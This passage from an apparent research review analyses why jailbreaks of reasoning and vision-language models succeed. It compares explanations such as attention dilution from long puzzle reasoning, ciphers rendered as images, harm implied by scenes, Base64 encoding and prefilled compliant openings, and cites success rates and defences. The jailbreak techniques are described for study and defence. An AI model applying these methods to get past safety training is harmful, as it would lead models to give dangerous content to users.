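Zhao and colleagues next compared the attention on the harmful words with the attention on the puzzle text in the prompt:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{attention to harmful words}}{\text{attention to the puzzle text}}$$

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, the longest version that fitted in memory. If we count only these two parts of the prompt, the harmful words' share of the attention fell from 16.0% to 13.6%. The change is small, and these lengths span less than a tenth of the range over which the refusal signal was measured.

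This ratio can't detect dilution in the ordinary softmax sense. Every attention weight in a head has the same denominator, the sum over all tokens, and that denominator cancels when we divide one weight by another:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{harmful}} a_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{puzzle}} a_j} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{harmful}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \in \text{puzzle}} e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores stay the same, thousands of extra reasoning tokens reduce the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. This is exact for one head and approximate for an average over heads. Since the ratio fell, the scores probably changed in favour of the puzzle, by about 0.18 on average.

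We should expect a model working on a puzzle to attend to the puzzle. Zhao and colleagues chose the ratio to remove the influence of length, but dilution is itself an effect of length. The ratio therefore measures something closer to distraction than to dilution, though it doesn't show that the shift affected refusal.

They also mapped attention in ten jailbreak samples. The first tokens of the harmful answers attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. This fits dilution, but the pattern should be compared with attention in refusals that follow equally long reasoning.

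### Why attention is weak evidence of cause

Even a clear fall in attention to harmful words wouldn't show that the fall caused the jailbreak. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of earlier language-processing networks. The weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of how much each word mattered, such as how far the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Very different sets of weights could also lead to the same prediction.

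This can happen when the tokens a head attends to have the same effect on refusal. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the value vector of each would add 1 to the refusal signal with full attention. The head adds 1 in total whether it splits its attention 90/10 or 10/90. This could easily occur in a reasoning model, because later tokens take in information from earlier ones. If the model has written that a request looks dangerous, attention to that sentence can add to the refusal signal just as attention to the request would.

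Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network can't set each weight independently, so it might never produce some of the alternative weights. Finding other weights that give the same prediction also doesn't prove that the original weights played no part.

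I think the reply succeeds against the broad claim that attention explains nothing, but it doesn't make attention weights sufficient evidence of a cause.

 

A model that is already going to answer might attend less to the signs of harm, so the shift in attention could be a result of the failure to refuse. To find the cause, researchers need to change the attention and check whether refusal changes too.

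### Removing the attention heads

Zhao and colleagues' last test partly addresses this. They picked the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 of Qwen3-14B whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer, then disabled them. The refusal signal flattened, and harmful instructions no longer stood out from harmless ones. Disabling six of the selected heads weakened the signal more than disabling six random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in later layers.

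This shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, which attention weights alone could not show, but it doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusal through them. Selecting heads whose attention to harmful words falls as reasoning gets longer favours heads that attended to those words in the first place. Disabling such heads should weaken the signal even if long reasoning had no effect on it. A fairer control would disable heads that attend to the harmful words just as much, but whose attention doesn't fall as reasoning gets longer.

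The experiment also measured only the refusal signal, not the model's answers. A more direct test would be to keep the long reasoning, raise the heads' attention to the harmful words back to its earlier level, and check whether the model refuses again.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested safety filters, which only classify text, by hiding harmful passages in neutral encyclopedia text. The average detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at 32,000. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution reduced detection more than length alone did.

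In six of the filters, Chen, Wu and Hu then increased selected heads' attention to the harmful passage eightfold. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads had almost no effect. Lost attention therefore seems to be part of the cause. But showing the filters only the harmful passage raised detection by 22.5 points, more than three times as much.

The filters had no puzzle to solve, so dilution can evidently occur without a competing task. Dilution may matter less for a model's own refusals, since 12,000 tokens of irrelevant text didn't generally weaken refusal in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

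In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in reasoning models with weak safety training. They trained a probe to estimate, at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. The estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal cut the attack success rate to below 10%.

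Gradual dilution doesn't predict such a sudden drop. These models also seem to have recognised the harm and still been able to refuse. Yin and colleagues' requests came without a long puzzle, however, so dilution could still contribute to the puzzle attack.

### More thinking as a defence

Nine months before Zhao and colleagues published their attack, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning usually makes models safer. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of thinking time. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as ignoring a planted message while doing arithmetic, the attacks often stopped working almost entirely as thinking time increased.

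The results for harmful requests were more mixed. More thinking made the models more robust to a set of 35 known jailbreaks, but it didn't clearly help against an automated attacker that could reword a request up to 25 times. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a reworded request may ask for information that the safety policy allows.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels of thinking time and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the middle three. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The attacks weren't designed to fill the model's reasoning with unrelated work, so these results don't directly contradict those of Zhao and colleagues.

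Zaremba and colleagues had also noticed an effect similar to the puzzle attack. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs that produced the most thinking than on inputs with a typical amount. They call this "nerd sniping" and describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker also sometimes found inputs that made the model spend its thinking on unrelated tasks, which they call a "distraction attack". The link between long thinking and attack success is only a correlation, though, and a confusing input could cause both.

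Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated this kind of experiment on 12 open reasoning models, with thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer thinking helped models ignore planted instructions; the share that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. But refusal rates on harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

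That result is evidence against the idea that the length of the reasoning alone weakens refusal. But reasoning about a harmful request may keep mentioning the harm, so it may not dilute the signal the way reasoning about a puzzle would.

### What the thinking is spent on

One way to reconcile these findings is that thinking protects a model only when it is about the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) offers some support. It studied harmful aims that a model has to piece together from a long context. More reasoning effort made responses safer at every context length, and helped most when the pieces were hardest to put together. The paper suggests that piecing together the aim and recognising the harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget.

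This is a more specific version of the distraction hypothesis, in which the limited resource is thinking tokens. It explains why a larger token budget could help even when the task is demanding. However, the evidence is partly observational, and extra effort may also change a model's style or make it more likely to consult its safety rules.

The topic of the reasoning can't fully explain the drop in safety, because the s1-32B model became less safe as it reasoned longer, apparently about the request itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were also much less safe with reasoning switched on than off. Training the 7B model to decide about safety before it reasoned lowered its attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 66.0% to 5.4%.

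Safety training probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Extra thinking can help a model apply safety rules only if the model has learned them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking made three open models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b became more cautious about both. In all four, the first 20% of the thinking largely settled whether the model would refuse. If that also holds for the puzzle attack, the order of the thinking could matter more than its length, because the model thinks about the puzzle first.

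A cleaner experiment would give one model the same plain request and the same number of thinking tokens in three conditions. The model would spend those tokens on the request, on copying text, or on a hard puzzle. If dilution is the cause, copying and the puzzle should weaken refusal equally, but if difficulty matters, the puzzle should weaken it more.

### Whether the result carries over to images

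A visual puzzle could also prompt long reasoning, but the number-chain jailbreak seems to work without it. It succeeded more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4V, which don't reason at length before answering, than on the reasoning models GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini. Images can also shorten a model's reasoning, as Sun and colleagues found when they gave Qwen3-VL-8B mathematics problems as pictures.

Blank images and padding barely changed the success rates in the earlier experiments, although image tokens could in principle dilute a refusal signal without any reasoning. Puzzle reasoning may draw more of the model's attention because what the model writes next depends on it.

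OpenAI's image experiments tested whether a version of o1 could identify objects in misleading pictures, not whether it would refuse a request, so they don't directly show how longer reasoning affects refusals. More thinking generally improved the model's accuracy, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that deliberately altered pictures still fooled it 39% of the time at the longest thinking time shown, down from 46%.

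McDonald and colleagues propose that extra thinking helps only if the model can represent the altered picture well enough to reason about it. In a version of InternVL 3.5, more thinking added little robustness until they retrained the image encoder to withstand such alterations. In Norman and Bobrow's terms, performance had been data-limited. Longer thinking may likewise do little for a model that has misread a blurred request, even if it helps one that has read the request correctly but is overloaded by another task.

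Pairing the number chain with a plainly worded request and varying the thinking budget would test whether the chain uses up a limited reasoning budget or causes refusal dilution. In the first case, a larger budget should make the model refuse more often. In the second, it should make the model refuse less often if the extra thinking goes into the chain.

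## Hidden intent, unfamiliar input and compliant openings

Most of the jailbreaks discussed so far combine extra work with a disguise, an odd format or a harmless start to the answer. Other experiments have tested those features with little or no added work, which gives some idea of how much of a jailbreak's success each could explain without distraction.

### One cipher in words and in pictures

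In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded 159 harmful requests in a cipher that the model had to decode with a key. One version was all text, and the other showed the key and the coded request as pictures.

| Model | Text, one try (%) | Pictures, one try (%) | Text, five tries (%) | Pictures, five tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
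| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5 | 62.3 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4 | 62.9 | 86.8 | 86.2 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images. Their main example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a gap of 30 points within five tries but only 11 on a single try. Gemini 3 Flash also had a clear gap on a single try. The gaps for the other four models are small enough to be due to chance.

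The two versions came with the same kind of instructions, but the picture ciphers were harder to decode. Haiku misunderstood 37.2% of them, compared with 0.6% of the text ciphers. Its refusals fell from 95.2% on text to 45.8% on pictures, but misunderstandings replaced most of the lost refusals, and harmful answers rose only from 3.9% to 13.5%. The gap could therefore come from safety training that transfers poorly to images, or from the extra work of decoding them.

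Excluding the ciphers it misunderstood, Haiku gave harmful answers to 3.9% of the text ciphers and 21.5% of the picture ciphers. These figures are rough because a model can refuse without having decoded the request. The same calculation gives the opposite result for riddles whose solutions revealed the request. Haiku misunderstood 37% of the riddles in text and 68% in pictures. It gave harmful answers to 35% of the remaining text riddles and 17% of the remaining picture riddles. Pictures made both tasks harder but weakened refusal only for the cipher, which neither distraction nor weak transfer easily explains.

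Concealment can't fully explain the cipher results either. The instructions had the model write out the decoded request before answering, so the harm was already in plain words. Yet the picture cipher succeeded 62.9% of the time on Qwen3-VL-235B. Song and colleagues' prompt, which also asked for a safety judgement after the transcript, protected the same model far better. The two tests used different requests and formats, but a plain transcript seems to offer little protection unless the model also has to judge it.

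Azulay and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a different attack, which replaces a harmful object or word with a harmless one. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the refusal signal in the late layers was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful images, and much lower after the substitution. The signal was low for both text and image substitutions, which suggests that the drop comes more from hiding the harmful content than from anything specific to images.

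Azulay and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce. In Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the hidden dangerous object stayed likely in the middle-to-late layers even though the picture showed a harmless one. They suggest that the model may work out the harmful meaning too late to trigger a refusal, and describe this evidence as preliminary. The test covered 20 pictures, and the model only had to describe the object in one word, which it could do without registering that a request about the object is harmful.

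As a defence, they ran a small filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on the answers to the picture cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. The answers are in ordinary words, so the filter doesn't have to decode anything and could help whichever explanation is right.

### Harm implied by an ordinary scene

In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested hidden intent without a cipher or an auxiliary task. Each input paired one picture of an activity with one question about it. The question didn't mention the harmful aim, so the model had to infer it from the picture. The benchmark has 75 such pairs, each in five visual styles.

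The attack success rate averaged 59.4% across eight models. It was 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 66.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Interpreting a scene takes much less processing than following a chain through 19 images, so hidden intent can evidently produce high success rates with very little added work.

But these rates may overstate the failure. The judge was given the harmful aim, while the model was given only a scene and a question that might have had an innocent purpose. The threshold was also low, at 3 out of 10 for harmfulness, with similar minimums for relevance and detail. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 50 responses, but the raters also knew the aim.

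Wu and colleagues then built an automated attack that can split a harmful request into several scenes, ask about each one in a separate conversation, and join the answers. The attack succeeded 71.2% of the time on average across the same eight models. The researchers tested its parts on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Input | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original request as text | 6.8 |
| List of subtasks as text | 6.8 |
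| Questions without the pictures | 6.8 |
| Questions with the pictures | 88.0 |
| Questions with checked and revised pictures | 94.8 |

The three text inputs succeeded on exactly the same requests, which is odd for such different inputs, but the jump to 88% is far too large for any error in those results to matter. However, the jump doesn't show that pictures weaken refusal, because a question without its picture leaves out most of what the model would need to give a harmful answer. A written description of each scene would have been a better control.

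When the scenes are in separate conversations, the model may never receive enough information to recognise the aim. Its failure is then data-limited in Norman and Bobrow's sense, so spare capacity wouldn't help. Filters had the same problem, as each received only half of the input. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the questions, and ShieldGemma 2 blocked 22% of the pictures.

The best evidence for concealment in the number-chain experiments is that splitting the request raised the success rate more than the chain did. But Dong and colleagues' text-based lookup task worked with the request in plain view, so concealment can't explain every jailbreak that adds work. Concealment could also work together with distraction, if other work makes it harder for the model to infer the aim from scattered clues. Extra work should then matter most when the request is well hidden but still possible to infer.

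### Gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that many jailbreaks exploit what they call mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from huge and varied data, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. It can therefore understand some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse.

Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. They tested 32 harmful requests. When asked directly, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered 3% of them, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When given a Base64 version, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text. As with the multi-image puzzles, a more capable model can be more vulnerable because it understands more formats.

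Wei and colleagues also listed "distractor" instructions, a series of unrelated requests, as a case of mismatched generalization. These raised the success rate to 44% on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. The distraction hypothesis would attribute the same result to the extra work of handling those requests. A "negated" version succeeded only 19% of the time on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude v1.3. Its name suggests that it told the models to ignore the extra requests. If so, the lower rates favour distraction over the simplest form of the unfamiliar-input explanation, because the prompt was at least as unusual. But ignoring the extra requests would also remove the harmless answers that might otherwise open the response, so the lower rates could also fit the compliant-opening explanation.

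*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks, proposing that techniques a model can resist one at a time may together produce an input that safety training doesn't protect against. Each component of the number-chain method could therefore have helped by making the input less familiar, even if none overloaded the model.

*Playing the Fool* (Jeong, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to multimodal models by blending harmful pictures with unrelated ones. On one category of requests, the success rate rose from 16% to 74% on GPT-4o and from 6% to 52% on o1 (*Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool*, 2025). Jeong and colleagues tried many versions of each input to measure the maximum risk, so these are not single-attempt rates.

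They also asked GPT-4V to rate how malicious the inputs were and how uncertain it was, both out of 10. Blending lowered the average maliciousness rating from 9.8 to 6.7 and raised uncertainty from 1.2 to 7.1. The model only had to rate the input, so the work of answering can't have caused these changes. Unfamiliarity may have caused them, but blending also makes a harmful object harder to see, which could explain them too. In a text version that blended words, GPT-4 could usually recover the originals, so difficulty reading the input is a less likely explanation there. Both attacks also asked about the harmless item, which gave the model an extra task when it answered.

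### Unfamiliar pictures beside a typed request

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, came closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) In one experiment they typed the harmful question in full and scrambled only the accompanying picture. GPT-4o mini refused 84% of the time with the original pictures, 74% with the mildest scrambling and 63% with the strongest. GPT-5's refusal rates were 98%, 91% and 85%.

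Concealment can't easily explain these falls because the question remained visible, although the original pictures may have contained extra signs of harm. Distraction is also possible, but the model could understand the question without making sense of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input weakens refusal before it weakens recognition of harm. When they asked GPT-4o mini to label the same inputs as harmful or harmless, its accuracy fell only from 39% on the original inputs to 34% on the unfamiliar versions. But GPT-5 labelled 6% of the original inputs correctly while refusing 98% of them, so the labels don't measure whatever recognition leads to refusal.

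They also found that unfamiliarity helps an attack only up to a point. They express the success rate as a product, like the one for the multi-image puzzles but with a separate factor for refusal:

$$\text{success} = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{does not refuse} \mid \text{understands}) \times P(\text{answers harmfully} \mid \text{both})$$

Making an input stranger can raise the second factor while lowering the other two. As the text in images became more irregular, refusals by Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell steadily from 59% to 6%, but the attack's success rate rose from 42% to 57% and then dropped to 11%. Yang and colleagues' crowded images produced a similar peak on GPT-4.1, where the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three unrelated pictures, 42% with nine and 21% with fifteen.

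The formula is equally consistent with overload, since too much work could also stop a model from understanding a request or answering it properly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their account is an interpretation and that they have not demonstrated the cause.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 harmful requests in one image format, each paired with a refusal, and added harmless examples to limit needless refusals.

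| Training format | Success with regular text images (%) | Success with irregular text images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48 | 60 |
| Regular text images | 2 | 26 |
| Irregular text images | 8 | 4 |

After either kind of training, attacks using scrambled pictures still succeeded 30% to 32% of the time. Training thus restored refusal almost completely for the format in the training data and less reliably for others, as the unfamiliar-input explanation predicts. The training didn't make the images easier to read, so the model must already have had enough capacity to read them and refuse.

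These formats demand little work, however, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the number chain. A successful repeat wouldn't fully rule out distraction, because practice might reduce the processing a model needs to recognise harm. A better test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in easy versions of a task, then make the task harder without changing its appearance. If refusals weakened again, unfamiliarity with the format couldn't be the reason.

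Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call an input unfamiliar because a model failed on it. Luo and colleagues found that diagram activations form a separate cluster, which is a sign of unfamiliarity that doesn't depend on the model's answer, but this can't show that unfamiliarity caused the jailbreak.

Wu and colleagues' results are evidence against unfamiliar appearance as a general explanation for why these attacks work. Attacks using ordinary pictures succeeded 61.5% of the time, and versions redrawn in styles such as pixel art or pencil sketch succeeded between 57.0% and 61.7% of the time. Safety training may lack examples of harm implied by a scene, whatever the style. If so, it would be hard to tell whether an attack works because the input is unfamiliar or because the intent is hidden.

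### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for compliant openings in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, a problem they call shallow safety alignment.

Suppose a model without safety training begins a harmful answer to 80% of harmful requests and finishes 90% of the answers it begins. It then gives full harmful answers to 72% of those requests. If safety training cuts the first figure to 1% but leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.9%. But anyone who can get the model to begin a harmful answer every time raises the total to 90%.

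To measure the depth of the training, Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions at each token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions assign to token $v$. Suppose the trained version gives a refusal word a probability of 98%, the base version gives it 5%, and both versions put the remaining probability on the same other word. The divergence is then about 2.8. If the trained version instead gives the refusal word 10%, the divergence is about 0.02. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

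Researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and let Llama 2 continue it. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with forty. When they instead started the base version's answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls shallow alignment a double-edged sword because defences can exploit it too.

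To defend against supplied openings, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks using these openings fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. On AdvBench, the success rate of an attack that uses automatically optimised text fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly.

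Llama 2 and the first Gemma models are old, but later work still treats the problem as current. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical account of it. A base model tends to continue a harmful answer if the beginning is long enough, and standard training barely changes its predictions that far into the answer. Because those predictions stay close to the base model's, further training also changes them little.

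*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that the depth of training's effect can change. It trained a model to assess a conversation, commit to a decision, and then answer. The effect of training was spread over the assessment and peaked around the decision. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. In reasoning models, the written reasoning may play a similar role, so the first words of the final answer may matter less.

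### Harmless openings and extra work

Qi and colleagues supplied openings that were already harmful, whereas the answer in the number-chain example opened with five digits, which don't commit the model to anything harmful. Wei and colleagues have some evidence that this difference matters. When they told GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic acceptance, it answered seven of 32 requests (22%), but only two (6%) when it had to begin with "Hello!" and one (3%) when asked directly. A neutral opening seems to have little effect by itself, perhaps because a refusal can still follow it naturally.

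The opening of an answer can also change a model's internal safety signals. Wu and colleagues tracked how closely the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B matched words associated with refusal and risk. When the model wrote the whole answer itself, this signal was weaker for their scenes than for a jailbreak that alters an image's pixels. When they started the answers to both attacks with the same eight tokens, the signal was slightly stronger for the scenes. A weak safety signal in the middle of an answer may therefore reflect what the model has already written as much as the input.

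The attacks that used scenes are hard to explain by compliant openings, since they didn't need a separate harmless task at the start. Xu and colleagues also compared three visual tasks with short answers of similar length, and the attacks succeeded at different rates. A direct test would be to apply Qi and colleagues' training to a multimodal model. If the model could then recover from harmful openings but the number chain still worked as well as before, the opening probably wouldn't be the main cause.

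An auxiliary task could also make refusal less likely by changing how the response begins, without exhausting any of the model's capacity. If the instructions require a digit first, the digit competes with the refusal phrase for the position where safety training has the most effect. A harder task might make the digit a stronger competitor by drawing the model's processing towards the correct digit.
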